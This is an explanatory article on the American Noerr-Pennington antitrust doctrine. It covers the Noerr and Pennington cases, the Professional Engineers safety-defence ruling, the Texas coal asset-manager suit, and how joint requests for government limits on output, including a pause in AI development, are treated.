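# Noerr-Pennington immunity when rival firms jointly ask government for a halt

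## Why rivals may not agree to produce less, and why asking government is different

Noerr-Pennington immunity is an American legal doctrine that protects people and firms from antitrust liability for genuine attempts to influence government action, even when the law or order they want would reduce competition. It is named after two Supreme Court decisions, *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) and *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), and many lawyers call it petitioning immunity. The doctrine matters most when competitors jointly ask government for something they could not lawfully arrange among themselves, such as a limit on how much each produces. It has recently become important to AI developers because plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow AI development.

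### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 federal statute, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade between the states. Read literally, this would outlaw most commerce, because every contract restrains the people who sign it. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that the section "cannot mean what it says", and courts have long read it to ban only unreasonable restraints.

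A plaintiff must also show an agreement. A firm that decides alone to make less or charge more does not violate section 1, however much its customers suffer, but two rivals that agree to do either may well violate it. The agreement can be unwritten or even tacit.

Courts judge the restraint in one of two ways. Under the per se rule, some agreements between rivals are unlawful without proof of their effects, because they are so plainly anticompetitive that studying the industry would add nothing. Price fixing is the standard case. Courts usually treat a bare agreement to limit output the same way, since limiting output also raises prices. They judge other agreements under the rule of reason, looking at the business, the history of the restraint and the reasons for it, and weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Other kinds of benefit do not count, despite the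 rule's name. An English case, *Mitchel v. Reynolds* (1711), illustrates a benefit that does count. The seller of a bakery had promised the buyer not to compete in the same area for a limited time. The promise removed a competitor for a while, but without such promises few people would pay a fair price for a going business, and fewer would build one.

An invented market shows why agreement matters. Firms A, B and C sell an identical product that costs $20 a unit to make. The price in dollars equals 140 minus their total monthly output in thousands of units, so the price rises when they make less. When the firms compete, each makes 30,000 units a month, the level at which none can gain by changing only its own output.

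| | Monthly output of A, B, C | Price | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compete | 30,000 each | $50 | $900,000 each |
| A cuts back alone | 20,000; 30,000; 30,000 | $60 | A $800,000; B and C $1.2 million each |
| All agree to cut back | 20,000 each | $80 | $1.2 million each |
| A breaks the agreement | 30,000; 20,000; 20,000 | $70 | A $1.5 million; B and C $1 million each |

If Firm A cuts back alone, it loses $100,000 a month and its rivals gain. If all three firms cut by a third, each gains $300,000 a month. Each then has a reason to cheat, so conspirators tend to watch one another's production figures. Customers buy 60,000 units instead of 90,000 and pay $30 more for each. That overcharge of $1.8 million a month is twice the firms' combined gain, because the firms also lose the profit on the 30,000 units they no longer sell.

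The Justice Department can prosecute such an agreement as a crime or bring a civil suit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil cases, and states can sue on behalf of their residents. Under section 4 of the Clayton Act of 1914, anyone whose business or property is injured by an antitrust violation can also sue for three times the loss, plus legal fees. In the example, these treble damages come to $5.4 million for each month of the agreement, against a joint gain of $900,000, so the firms can expect to gain only if the chance of having to pay is below one in six.

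Customers often sue as a class. In New Mexico, consumers, businesses and local governments accuse Hess, Pioneer, Continental and other producers of conspiring to slow shale oil production, and a federal judge has let the core of their case proceed, according to Law360's *Hess, Pioneer, Others Can't Duck Shale Oil Price-Fix Claims*. Since *Illinois Brick v. Illinois* (1977), however, usually only those who bought directly from a member of the conspiracy can claim federal damages. Buyers further down the chain of sale must rely on state law or ask for an injunction.

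### Why public safety does not excuse a private restraint

Firms that jointly hold back a dangerous product will want to argue that they are protecting the public. The National Society of Professional Engineers tried that defence and lost. The society had 69,000 members, and from 1964 its code of ethics forbade them to give prospective clients any price information that would help the clients compare engineers before choosing one. If a client insisted, the engineer had to withdraw. The society did not fix fees. It argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to do cheap, inferior work that would endanger public health and safety.

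The federal government sued in 1972. The trial court condemned the ban without deciding whether the danger was real, and the Supreme Court held that it did not have to decide that. The ban could have protected the public only by keeping fees up, so the society's defence effectively admitted that the ban suppressed price competition. Congress had already decided, in passing the Sherman Act, that competition generally produces better and safer goods as well as cheaper ones. Justice Stevens called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Many products can hurt people, including the cars, drugs, foods and aircraft components he mentioned, and if judges reopened Congress's decision for every hazardous trade, there would soon be nothing left of the statute.

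The obvious economic objection is that competition gives sellers little reason to protect strangers. Customers bargain for their own safety, but a bridge that falls also kills people who never hired an engineer. The Court was willing to assume that competition sometimes fails, but it held that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous. An industry that thinks itself special may instead ask Congress for an antitrust exemption, as farm cooperatives, insurers and newspapers have successfully done.

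The Court said explicitly that an engineer who independently declined to quote a price broke no law. Of the eight justices who took part, five joined the passage on the rule of reason, while Harry Blackmun and William Rehnquist accepted the result without joining that passage. Later courts have still treated the point as settled, and the Supreme Court repeated in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) that social justifications do not make a restraint of trade any less unlawful.

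### Coal output and climate pledges

A court in Texas now has the same argument before it, this time about climate change rather than unsafe bridges. In November 2024 eleven states, later thirteen, sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, three of the world's largest asset managers. The three hold shares in nine competing coal companies, and together own between a quarter and a third of the stock in most of them. The states allege that the managers agreed to use those shares to press the companies to mine less coal, and cite as evidence two public initiatives whose members pledged to work towards net zero emissions. In their complaint, which appears in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Republican-Led States v. the Big Three Complaint* (2024), the states answered the environmental justification in advance by quoting Stevens on Congress's judgment in favour of competition.

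In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission and the U.S. Department of Justice sided with the states in a statement of interest, a brief that the US government files in a suit between other parties and that does not bind the judge. The *Statement of Interest of the Federal Trade Commission and the United States* (2025) argues that carbon reduction is no more a defence here than it would be for airlines that fixed prices and so flew less. The agencies also took a broad view of what counts as an agreement, relying on *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). In that case, a cinema manager sent the same letter to eight film distributors, telling each that the others had it too, and asked them to restrict later showings of certain films. The distributors did so. The Supreme Court held that rivals who knowingly accept an invitation to a common plan have conspired, even without a previous agreement.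 In announcing the brief, the Federal Trade Commission stressed that public, industry-wide initiatives may still violate the Act.

Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the case go forward on 1 August 2025. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025), he called the existence of an agreement "a close call". Similar behaviour by rivals is not enough to show an agreement, since each may have reached the same decision on its own. A plaintiff without direct evidence also needs facts that point to coordination, which lawyers call plus factors. Kernodle found no direct evidence, because a manager who signs a climate pledge makes a promise to the public, not necessarily to the other signatories. He did find parallel conduct in the managers' pledges, votes and meetings with coal companies. He also found three plus factors: a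 shared moral motive to fight climate change, a financial stake in dearer coal, and an alleged agreement to make the companies disclose their future output. The moral motive did not excuse the managers and helped the states show a reason to conspire, which should worry anyone who plans to defend a restraint on grounds of conscience.

A judge deciding a motion to dismiss must take the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so this ruling left the facts in dispute. Columbia Law School's *Climate Skeptics Rush to Misuse Texas v. BlackRock* (2025) makes this point in reply to readers who overstate the ruling. The states point out that the coal companies' output fell by 18 to 19 percent between 2019 and 2022 while prices rose by 21 to 25 percent. The managers would measure from 2020, when the pandemic had already cut demand, and output rose from that year. S&P Global (2025) reported that broader economic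 and logistical forces appear to have constrained production.

Vanguard settled in February 2026. It denied acting unlawfully, but agreed to pay $29.5 million and not to urge any company, for five years, to take a particular course to cut carbon emissions, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*. BlackRock and State Street kept litigating, and in May 2026 they were asking the judge to narrow the claims, arguing that too many markets and third parties stand between their investments and retail electricity prices, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*.

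### When slower improvement counts as lower output

Coal output is measured in tons, but AI models have no such obvious quantity, and a developer that improves its models more slowly may still sell more subscriptions every month. An agreement among developers to slow down might still restrain trade. In the coal case, the Federal Trade Commission and U.S. Department of Justice argued that rivals restrain trade even if they only slow the growth of output, because the right comparison is with the quantity, quality and prices the market would have produced without their agreement. Kernodle accepted that comparison for coal tonnage.

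Suppose, again with invented figures, that customers pay $20 a month for a model that completes 60 of the 100 tasks they give it, and that competition is on course to bring them one that completes 80 by the summer. If the developers agree to hold back the better model and keep the price at $20, each completed task will still cost 33 cents instead of falling to 25. Customers will then pay a third more per completed task than they would have, even though the monthly price hasn't risen. The Justice Department used a similar theory in 1969, when it accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled without a trial.

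Proof is harder because nobody can observe the model that would have existed, and a plaintiff who wants damages must put a dollar value on its absence. Michigan ran into a similar difficulty with its claim that oil companies had colluded to delay the energy transition. *Court Nixes Michigan's Novel Antitrust Case Targeting Big Oil* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that a court dismissed the case in September 2026 because it was not convinced that the alleged conspiracy had directly caused overcharges for energy. A government suit for an injunction would not need a damages figure. Courts also tend to reserve the per se rule for restraints they know well, so they might apply the fuller inquiry of the rule of reason to a private pause, in which AI developers slow down together with no law requiring it. Even then, *Professional Engineers* would bar the argument that competition itself is too dangerous.

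### Private agreement, joint request, government limit

If firms A, B and C promise one another to make only 20,000 units each, section 1 applies in full to their private agreement. If they instead keep making 30,000 each and jointly ask the legislature to cap every producer at 20,000, petitioning immunity protects the request. The Supreme Court held in *Noerr* that the Sherman Act does not reach joint efforts to persuade government to restrain trade. If the legislature then passes the cap, the limit is a government act. The firms obey, the price rises to $80 and each firm earns its $1.2 million, as it would under the private agreement.

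Customers lose as much from a statute limiting output as they would from a conspiracy to do the same, and the firms may want the statute for the same selfish reason. But public officials made the decision, and they could have refused or capped the price along with the output. In *Professional Engineers*, the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by citing a statute that required federal agencies to choose engineers by a similar method. The Supreme Court answered that one buyer's decision to forgo price competition does not authorise sellers to impose that choice on all other buyers. Courts can also hardly punish an industry's members for asking Congress to limit competition after telling them that Congress is the place to make that case.

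State-action immunity, which comes from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), protects restraints that a state itself imposes. In that case the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that restricted raisin sales to keep up the price. State-action immunity covers the rule a state adopts, while petitioning immunity covers the request for it. Congress needs no such immunity, because it can override its own earlier statutes.

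A single campaign can mix protected and unprotected conduct. Say the three firms send their joint letter to the legislature on Monday, and on Tuesday agree to drop to 20,000 units immediately, as a show of good faith while the legislators deliberate. The letter is immune, but customers who pay $80 in the meantime can sue over the agreed cut for three times the overcharge.

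## Railroads against truckers: Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr (1961)

Petitioning immunity began with a dispute between railroads and truckers. In 1930 railroads in the north-eastern United States had almost no competition for long-distance freight. By the late 1940s they were losing business to heavy trucks, which charged about four times as much per ton-mile but delivered faster and went from door to door. In *Noerr Motor Freight v. Eastern Railroad Pres. Conf* (1957), the trial judge, Thomas J. Clary, thought the railroads should have improved their own service or run trucks themselves. The Pennsylvania Railroad had run trucks during the 1930s but gave up, largely because Pennsylvania's weight limits made them unprofitable. In 1949 the railroads decided to press for tighter weight limits and heavier taxes on trucks across the region.

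### A campaign under other people's names

That August the Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference, an association of railroad heads, hired the New York public relations firm Carl Byoir & Associates for $75,000 a year plus expenses. Byoir wrote publicity for a client and released it through people who seemed to have no connection with that client, a method the trade called the third-party technique. Every firm the railroads interviewed for the job had proposed using it.

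New Jersey Automobile Owners, for example, claimed to speak for ordinary motorists. Clary found that its real office was in Byoir's New York headquarters and that its New Jersey address was a small apartment. When one editor suggested that the group was a front, Byoir's agent drafted a denial and sent it to every newspaper editor in the state, and the railroads paid the postage. Byoir also supplied data to freelance writers and paid them while they researched articles against trucks. When a national magazine published one of these articles, Byoir circulated reprints to legislators.

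The most elaborate deception concerned a road test. Eleven states and the District of Columbia paid for engineers to run loaded trucks day and night over a mile of concrete highway in Maryland. The engineers found that pavement laid on granular soil suffered very little damage, whatever the load. Where the soil was fine and wet, passing trucks pumped it out from under the concrete, which then cracked, and heavier trucks did this faster. Byoir persuaded the federal official in charge to approve a shortened film of the test that left out the finding about granular soil, so an ordinary viewer would conclude that big trucks alone break roads.

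By early 1952 the railroads had won something in each of the four states where Byoir did most of its work.

| State | Some of the groups that carried the message | What the railroads gained |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | New Jersey Automobile Owners; Citizens Tax Study Foundation | A lower axle-weight limit and higher truck fees |
| New York | Empire State Transport League, which had a desk in a stenographer's office | A tax on heavy trucks by weight and distance |
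| Ohio | Save Our Highways Club | Truck licence fees about 30 percent higher |
| Pennsylvania | The State Grange, a farmers' organisation; the Association of Township Supervisors | The governor's veto of the Fair Truck Bill |

The Fair Truck Bill would have let trucks on Pennsylvania roads weigh up to 60,000 pounds, instead of 45,000 or 50,000 (the court records differ). Both houses passed it by large majorities in 1951. Byoir then recruited 21 witnesses from 21 organisations for the governor's public hearing, while its statistician supplied figures to the state highway department, which recommended a veto. Governor John Fine vetoed the bill in January 1952. In an internal memo that Clary thought exaggerated in places, Byoir claimed that the veto kept $5 million worth of freight on the Pennsylvania Railroad. The truckers suspected the railroads but could prove little until a former Byoir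 employee gave them some of the firm's papers.

The truckers had used similar tactics on a smaller scale. They got people in other industries to lobby legislators without mentioning who had asked them to, and they presented an engineering professor on their payroll as an independent expert. In one year they gave roughly $40,000 to each of the two main parties.

### Eighteen cents each, and a ban on lobbying

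Forty-one Pennsylvania truck operators and their trade association sued 24 railroads, the presidents' conference and Byoir in 1953. They relied on section 1 of the Sherman Act and on section 2, which forbids firms to monopolise a trade or conspire to do so. The railroads counterclaimed that the truckers had conspired against them in the same way.

Clary heard the case without a jury for almost four months. He accepted that members of an industry may seek legislation together, and he found no proof of bribery, but he held that the railroads had broken the law. In his view, they had set out to destroy a competitor by deceiving officials. He also found that they had damaged the truckers' reputation with customers and the public, which hurt the truckers whether or not any law passed. He called the third-party technique the "Big Lie". He dismissed the railroads' counterclaim because the truckers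 had mostly asked for laws to help themselves, and had attacked the railroads only in self-defence.

Clary (1958) set the remedies in his second opinion in the case, *Noerr Motor Freight v. Eastern Railroad Pres. Conf*. The two sides had agreed before trial that the operators would claim only the business they lost through the veto. Clary held that nobody can recover damages for a valid act of government, so he awarded each operator a nominal six cents, trebled to eighteen. The trade association recovered $652,074, three times the $217,358 it had spent defending itself, and another $200,000 for its lawyers.

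The injunction mattered more than the money. Clary forbade the railroads to work together to turn the public or legislators against truckers with the aim of restricting competition from trucks. They could not jointly support any new truck tax or weight limit, even under their own names. They could still ask government for benefits to themselves and openly oppose the repeal of existing truck taxes and weight limits. A joint letter to a state senator supporting a new truck tax could therefore have put the railroads in contempt of court, even if all 24 had signed it and every word was true.

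Two judges on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit voted to affirm Clary's judgment in full in *Noerr Motor Freight, Inc. v. Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference* (1959). Chief Judge John Biggs dissented. He thought the railroads' and truckers' methods were the same in substance, and could not see how the Sherman Act made the railroads' campaign illegal but the truckers' a fair reply.

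### Black's argument

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* on 20 February 1961. Justice Hugo Black began his opinion with a point both lower courts had accepted, that the Sherman Act applies to restraints created by private people and companies. When a valid law or executive decision restrains trade, nobody has violated the Act, because elected officials have the job of deciding whether such a law should exist. Black cited *Parker v. Brown*, the raisin case that established state-action immunity. The veto of the Fair Truck Bill kept trucks out of profitable business, but the governor had the authority to issue it.

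Black still had to decide whether the railroads could combine to ask for the veto, so he compared their combination with the kinds that courts normally condemn. In an ordinary conspiracy, firms give up their own freedom to compete, or help one another take away someone else's, by fixing prices, dividing markets or organising a boycott. Railroads that jointly ask for a weight limit have done none of these things. Each can still set its own rates and compete for customers, and the trucks can carry the same loads as before until a legislature decides otherwise. Black treated this difference as a warning against applying the Act, but was not sure it was enough by itself.

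Black also relied on the needs of representative government. Legislators are supposed to act for the public, which they can hardly do unless people can tell them what they want. If the Sherman Act left government free to restrain trade but punished people for asking it to, the Act would regulate politics as well as business, and Black found no sign in its history that Congress had meant it to. That reading would also raise a serious constitutional question, since the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. The Court was unwilling to assume that Congress had intended to invade that right.

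The railroads had asked for limits on truckers. Justice Black's reasoning applies at least as well to firms that ask for a limit on themselves, provided they keep competing until the limit takes effect.

### Why a selfish motive made no difference

Clary had found that the railroads' only purpose was to destroy the truckers. Black was sceptical, because the only evidence for this was the campaign itself. But he accepted the finding for the sake of argument and held that it did not affect the outcome, because people often ask for laws in the hope of helping themselves and hurting their competitors.

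He justified protecting them on the practical ground that those who stand to gain from a law often know the most about its subject. The railroads knew a good deal about freight and its effect on roads. If a financial interest disqualified people from speaking, government would lose much of its information, and people would lose the right to petition in the cases where they had the most at stake. It would make little sense for a court to protect a railroad that sincerely worried about bridges but punish another for saying the same thing to win back freight business.

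Noerr makes motive irrelevant to whether a joint request to government is lawful. Evidence of motive can still help a plaintiff show that the same firms also made a private agreement, as it did in the Texas coal case.

Black had more trouble with the deception. He agreed that the third-party technique fell far short of accepted ethical standards, but he thought the Sherman Act set rules for trade, not for political campaigns, a subject on which Congress had always legislated cautiously. He added that Clary could not really have based his decision on the technique, because the truckers had used it too and Clary had not held them liable. Clary had not identified any particular statement as false, only a habit of distorting fragments of truth by emphasis and repetition. Noerr is therefore much weaker authority on deliberate lies to officials than people sometimes suppose.

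### Harm from the campaign itself

The truckers had one argument that did not depend on the veto. A trucking company can lose business as soon as a magazine article turns shippers against trucks, even if no legislature acts. Clary had found that the railroads wanted to hurt the truckers' business whether or not they got their laws, and that they had succeeded. On this view, the campaign was a private attack on a competitor, and the government's part in it was irrelevant.

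The Supreme Court found no evidence that the railroads had tried directly to persuade anyone not to deal with the truckers. Every circular, speech and article in the record was, in one way or another, an argument that trucks damaged roads or broke the law, and a call for higher charges, stricter enforcement or lower weight limits. Any public campaign for a law against some group is likely to damage that group's reputation, and the campaigners will know this and may well be pleased. If such harm were enough to make a campaign illegal, Black wrote, all such campaigns would be illegal.

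Suppose a furniture maker reads a railroad advertisement calling for lower truck weight limits because heavy trucks crack bridges, and switches its deliveries to rail. Its trucking company has lost a customer as a side effect of a political argument, and Noerr bars an antitrust claim over that loss. If the trucking company instead lost the customer because the railroads had agreed to refuse freight from any manufacturer that also used trucks, the railroads could not defend their boycott by pointing out that they were also asking for a weight limit.

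The injury may have been smaller than Clary believed. Biggs noted in the Third Circuit that no individual trucker had shown any loss of business from the bad publicity. The railroads even argued that their campaign should have brought the truckers customers by accusing them of charging unfairly low prices. Black thought this argument had considerable appeal, though it is hard to reconcile with Clary's figures of 6 cents per ton-mile for trucks and 1.4 cents for rail.

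Black wrote that the Act might apply if a publicity campaign were a "mere sham" to cover direct interference with a competitor's business, and the sham exception grew from this remark. But nobody doubted that the railroads wanted the laws they asked for, and they had obtained several of them. Although the truckers lost the case, Pennsylvania had by then enacted a law allowing heavier trucks.

### Constitution or statute?

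Lawyers still disagree about what kind of rule Noerr created. The railroads had pleaded the First Amendment as a separate defence, but Black said in a footnote that the Court did not need to consider it. Strictly, then, he interpreted the Sherman Act and used the right to petition as a reason for his reading. Lawyers call this constitutional avoidance. When a court can read a statute in two ways, it chooses the reading that does not force it to decide whether the statute is constitutional.

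Many later accounts skip this step. The First Amendment encyclopedia at Middle Tennessee State University says Noerr held that the suit against the railroads violated the right to petition, which is more than Black decided. The Supreme Court added to the confusion in *California Motor Transp. Co. v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), where the majority said that Noerr had rested "on two grounds" and quoted Black on both representative government and the right to petition. Justice Antonin Scalia later preferred a third explanation, that petitioning immunity follows from state-action immunity, because if a state may restrain trade, people may ask it to. A practitioners' handbook chapter, *The basis of the Noerr-Pennington doctrine*, concludes that the question remains unresolved.

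Whether Noerr only interprets the Sherman Act or states a constitutional rule would matter most if Congress wanted to change the rule. Congress could, for example, amend the Act to make competitors liable when they secretly pay for a campaign in favour of a law that restrains trade. If Noerr only interprets the present Act, the amendment would override it on that point. The railroads would then have to persuade a court that the Constitution protects secret sponsorship, which is a harder argument than the one they won with in 1961. If Noerr is a constitutional rule that already covers their methods, Congress could not override it by statute. A law against all joint requests for a restraint would almost certainly fail either way, because the First Amendment itself protects open petitioning.

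The same issue arises under state law, because a plaintiff who cannot sue under the Sherman Act may try a state antitrust statute or an unfair competition claim. The Supreme Court's reading of a federal statute does not control what those state laws mean, but the First Amendment limits all of them.

Noerr seems best read as an interpretation of the Sherman Act, made partly for constitutional reasons. If so, both the Act and the Constitution protect competitors who openly and honestly ask for a law. Protection for front groups and other deceptions is less secure, because much of it may depend on the Act alone.

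### The case for overruling Noerr

People worried early on about this outer part of the immunity. *Antitrust's Newest Quagmire*, a *Michigan Law Review* article published a few years after the Pennington decision extended the rule, warned that business planners might treat the two cases as safe havens for conduct they had previously avoided. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, went further in *Antitrust and Corruption* (2020), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He argues that the Supreme Court or Congress should overrule Noerr and leave defendants to rely on the First Amendment directly.

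Wu notes that the politicians who passed the antitrust laws between 1890 and 1914 were worried about corporate power over legislatures, and that critics accused companies such as Standard Oil of bribing officials to hurt smaller competitors. Nothing in the text of the Sherman Act exempts a firm that restrains trade by corrupting the government. Wu concludes that Black misread the statute to avoid a constitutional question, and that later courts relied on the misreading without revisiting that question. As a result, courts have extended the immunity to conduct that neither Congress nor the Constitution protects. In 2001, for instance, a federal court in Louisiana held that it covered a riverboat company accused of bribing officials to keep competitors from getting a licence. Other courts have applied it to false statements.

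Wu also rejects Scalia's explanation. Government may execute people and seize property, but nobody thinks this makes people who lobby for an execution or a seizure immune from the bribery laws. Their only protection is whatever the First Amendment gives them. Wu would treat antitrust defendants the same way. A judge would first ask whether the conduct violates the antitrust laws, and then whether the First Amendment protects it anyway. A coal company that published accurate criticism of wind power would be protected. It would have less protection if it used front groups to hide its role, and none if it paid bribes.

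Wu's historical argument is only partly convincing. It shows that Congress feared corruption, but not that Congress wrote the Sherman Act to police political campaigns. Some of the evidence, such as the complaints about the New Haven railroad's hold over state governments, also dates from well after the Act passed in 1890. Wu's argument about bribery is stronger. Nothing in Black's reasoning seems to protect bribery, since a bribe gives the government no information about freight or roads.

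Biggs made the main argument against Wu's position in his 1959 dissent, six decades before Wu wrote. He argued that people who fear prosecution or treble damages will stop petitioning, and that legislators will hear less from those whom their laws affect. A constitutional defence helps less than an immunity if defendants must go through a long trial to establish it, and the railroads waited eight years to win. Wu's test could easily require such a trial, because the judge may have to weigh the value of the speech against the harm to competition.

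Clary's judgment is also awkward for Wu. Clary did roughly what Wu recommends, finding an antitrust violation and rejecting the First Amendment defence after considering it, and he ended up forbidding 24 companies to support a truck tax together. Courts protect political speech much more strongly now than they did in 1958, so a judge today would probably not issue that injunction. But Clary was careful and had 968 exhibits in front of him, and he still excused in one industry what he condemned in the other. Other judges might do no better at deciding which side of a political fight behaved reasonably.

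Defenders of Noerr can add that it gives immunity only from antitrust liability. Prosecutors can still charge a company that bribes a governor. Biggs also pointed out that Congress could deal with disguised propaganda through other laws, as it had already done. This reply is weaker for victims, because a bribery conviction does not by itself compensate a competitor who lost a licence.

Courts could address most of Wu's examples with a narrower reform that keeps the immunity for genuine requests but excludes bribery and deliberate fraud. Wu thinks it too convoluted to make a judge consider, in the middle of an antitrust case, whether the Constitution protects bribery, but judges should be able to answer that question quickly. Front groups are harder, and Wu concedes that the First Amendment may protect a campaign that only creates a false impression of public support.

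Overruling Noerr would change little for competitors who make a truthful request in their own names. Wu accepts that the First Amendment would protect a railroad that supported a climate law because it expected the law to hurt truckers. Competitors who paid groups that appeared independent to ask on their behalf would face more legal risk.

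## Coal operators and the miners' union: United Mine Workers v. Pennington (1965)

*Noerr* was almost entirely about a lobbying campaign. In *United Mine Workers of America v. Pennington* (1965), lobbying was one part of an alleged plan that also included private agreements on wages, land and prices. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the lobbying was immune even if it was part of an unlawful plan, but that this immunity did not extend to the private agreements.

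### The alleged plan to shrink the coal industry

The case began when the trustees of the United Mine Workers' welfare fund sued the owners of Phillips Brothers Coal Company for about $55,000 in royalties owed under a 1950 national wage agreement. Phillips replied that the trustees, the union and several large coal companies had conspired to restrain and monopolise trade. It had gone out of business at the end of 1958 and claimed $100,000 in losses.

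According to Phillips, the union and the large companies had decided that the industry produced too much coal and that the small companies should go out of business. The union would stop trying to control working hours, and would accept and help finance machines that replaced many of its members. In return, wages and royalties would rise as the machines made miners more productive. The union would demand the same rates from small mines, whether or not they had machines.

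Higher wages raise the cost of coal much more at a mine without machines than at a mechanised one. In an invented example, a miner produces 20 tons a day with machinery and 8 tons without it. An extra $4 a day in wages then adds 20 cents to the cost of a ton at the mechanised mine and 50 cents at the other. A large company might gladly pay the extra 20 cents if the extra 50 cents drove enough of its competitors out of business.

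Phillips also accused the large companies of refusing to lease coal land to nonunion operators and, from 1958, of refusing to trade coal with them. The rest of the alleged plan involved the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power producer that bought coal both under long-term contracts and on the spot market, for prompt delivery. The union and the companies jointly persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a minimum wage for firms that sold coal to the TVA. This wage was much higher than the minimum in other industries and made it hard for small companies to compete for the long-term contracts. Many spot purchases were exempt from the wage requirement, so the union and the companies urged the TVA to make fewer of them. Four large companies, two of them partly owned by the union, then allegedly agreed to cut their spot prices to drive out the remaining small sellers.

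After a five-week trial the jury awarded Phillips $90,000 against the union, or $270,000 after trebling. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit affirmed.

### Why the wage agreement was exposed

The union's first defence, which was separate from the question of petitioning, relied on the exemption from antitrust law that federal labour statutes give to many union activities. The union argued that this exemption covered any agreement about wages. Justice Byron White, writing for the Court, disagreed. A union may agree on a wage scale with a group of employers and then decide for itself to demand the same wages from every other mine, even if it suspects that some cannot afford them. But it loses the exemption if it promises one group of employers to impose those wages on their competitors.

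White objected to the promise because it took away the union's freedom to decide at each mine whether a strike was worthwhile, or whether to accept lower wages for a while to keep a weak mine open. Once it had promised, the union had to pursue the large companies' interest at every mine, even against the interest of the miners who worked there. White thought this loss of independence was reason enough to deny the exemption, whether or not anyone meant to ruin the small mines. He was more dismissive of any claim to exemption for the alleged price-cutting, which he called "frivolous at best".

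White did not find that the union had promised to impose equal wages. Such a promise would be hard to prove, because a union that had made one would bargain in much the same way as a union that simply wanted equal wages. White said that a plaintiff needs some further evidence of conspiracy, direct or indirect. Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black and Tom Clark, would have required less. He would have treated an industry-wide agreement on wages that some operators could not afford, made to force them out, as enough to establish a violation unless the defendants could rebut it.

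Petitioning immunity could not protect the wage agreement either, because the parties were not asking the government for anything. The wage scale would take effect through contracts and strikes, and no official would have a chance to refuse it.

### Why the lobbying stayed protected

The Sixth Circuit had read Noerr as protecting lobbyists only if they did not intend to further an illegal conspiracy. This reading seems natural under ordinary conspiracy law, where a lawful act such as hiring a van can still be a step in a bank robbery. The trial judge had similarly told the jury that the approach to the Secretary was legal unless it was part of a conspiracy to drive small operators out of business.

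White held that both lower courts had misunderstood Noerr. In that case, the Supreme Court had protected the railroads' lobbying even though it assumed their only purpose was to destroy the truckers. Competitors may therefore lobby together even if they hope to eliminate other firms. White added that such lobbying is lawful even "as part of a broader scheme itself violative of the Sherman Act". He ordered a new trial because the trial judge's instructions would have let the jury find the union liable for its lobbying alone.

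Justice White gave little explanation of why a broader scheme makes no difference, but the concern in Noerr for the flow of information to government supports his conclusion. The Secretary of Labor needed to hear about coal wages from the people who paid and earned them, whatever else those people were doing, and he remained free to consult the small mines and turn the request down. If an illegal agreement elsewhere removed the protection, firms accused of price fixing would risk treble damages whenever they spoke jointly to officials about their industry, even if the accusation later proved false.

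This protection means that conspirators can use a lawful request to finish what they began by unlawful agreement, and an official who knows nothing of the agreement may help them. The Sixth Circuit's approach would have deterred some of this, but only by making the right to petition depend on what a jury later thought of the petitioners' other dealings.

The decision also widened Noerr's reach. The railroads had aimed their campaign mainly at legislators, a governor and the public, while the coal companies and the union approached a cabinet officer and a government-owned buyer, the TVA. White treated these two approaches alike, although the TVA was deciding what coal to buy, not what rules to set for others.

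### Dividing one scheme into parts

After Pennington, a court has to take an alleged scheme apart and consider each act separately.

| Alleged act | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Joint request to the Secretary of Labor for a minimum wage | Immune, and no damages for the order that followed |
| Joint request to the TVA to buy less on the spot market | Immune |
| The union's own decision to demand equal wages everywhere | Lawful without petitioning immunity |
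| The union's promise to the large companies to impose their wage scale on other mines | Exposed if proved |
| The companies' agreement not to lease land to nonunion operators or trade coal with them | No petitioning immunity |
| Agreed price-cutting on the spot market | Exposed if proved |

The division affects damages as well as liability. The trial judge had told the jury to include every loss that resulted directly from any part of the conspiracy. White held that Phillips could recover nothing for the minimum wage order, because the request for it was lawful and it was issued by a public official whom nobody had accused of joining the conspiracy. If a small mine lost $30,000 because of the order and $60,000 because of the agreed price-cutting, the trial judge's instruction would produce a trebled award of $270,000, while Pennington allows $180,000. Phillips had virtually conceded that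 it was claiming no damages for being shut out of the market for long-term TVA contracts, which it had no immediate prospect of entering.

White distinguished *Continental Ore v. Union Carbide* (1962), in which a subsidiary of one of the alleged conspirators had bought vanadium for the Canadian government during the war and shut out a competitor on its parent's orders. No Canadian official had told it to exclude the competitor, and the record did not show that any would have approved. The Court had let the plaintiff rely on those purchases and claim damages for them, so a private firm is not treated as the government merely because it does some of the government's work.

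Immunity can also depend on timing. A chapter in a handbook on the doctrine, *What encompasses petitioning?*, cites a 2006 appeals court decision about the cancer drug tamoxifen for the point that the immunity does not cover "anticompetitive action in advance of the government's adopting industry's anticompetitive standard". That would leave companies unprotected if they asked for a minimum wage and began enforcing it on one another's suppliers before the Secretary answered. It would also leave unprotected the output cut in the earlier example, which the three firms made on Tuesday after writing to the legislature on Monday.

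Phillips had to retry its case without treating the lobbying as a wrong, and it lost because the trial judge found that it had not proved the conspiracy.

### Lobbying as evidence of something else

In footnote 3 of his opinion, White wrote that the judge at the second trial could still admit evidence of the lobbying if it was probative and not unduly prejudicial. He relied on an established rule that conduct nobody can sue over may still help show the "purpose and character" of the conduct at issue in a suit.

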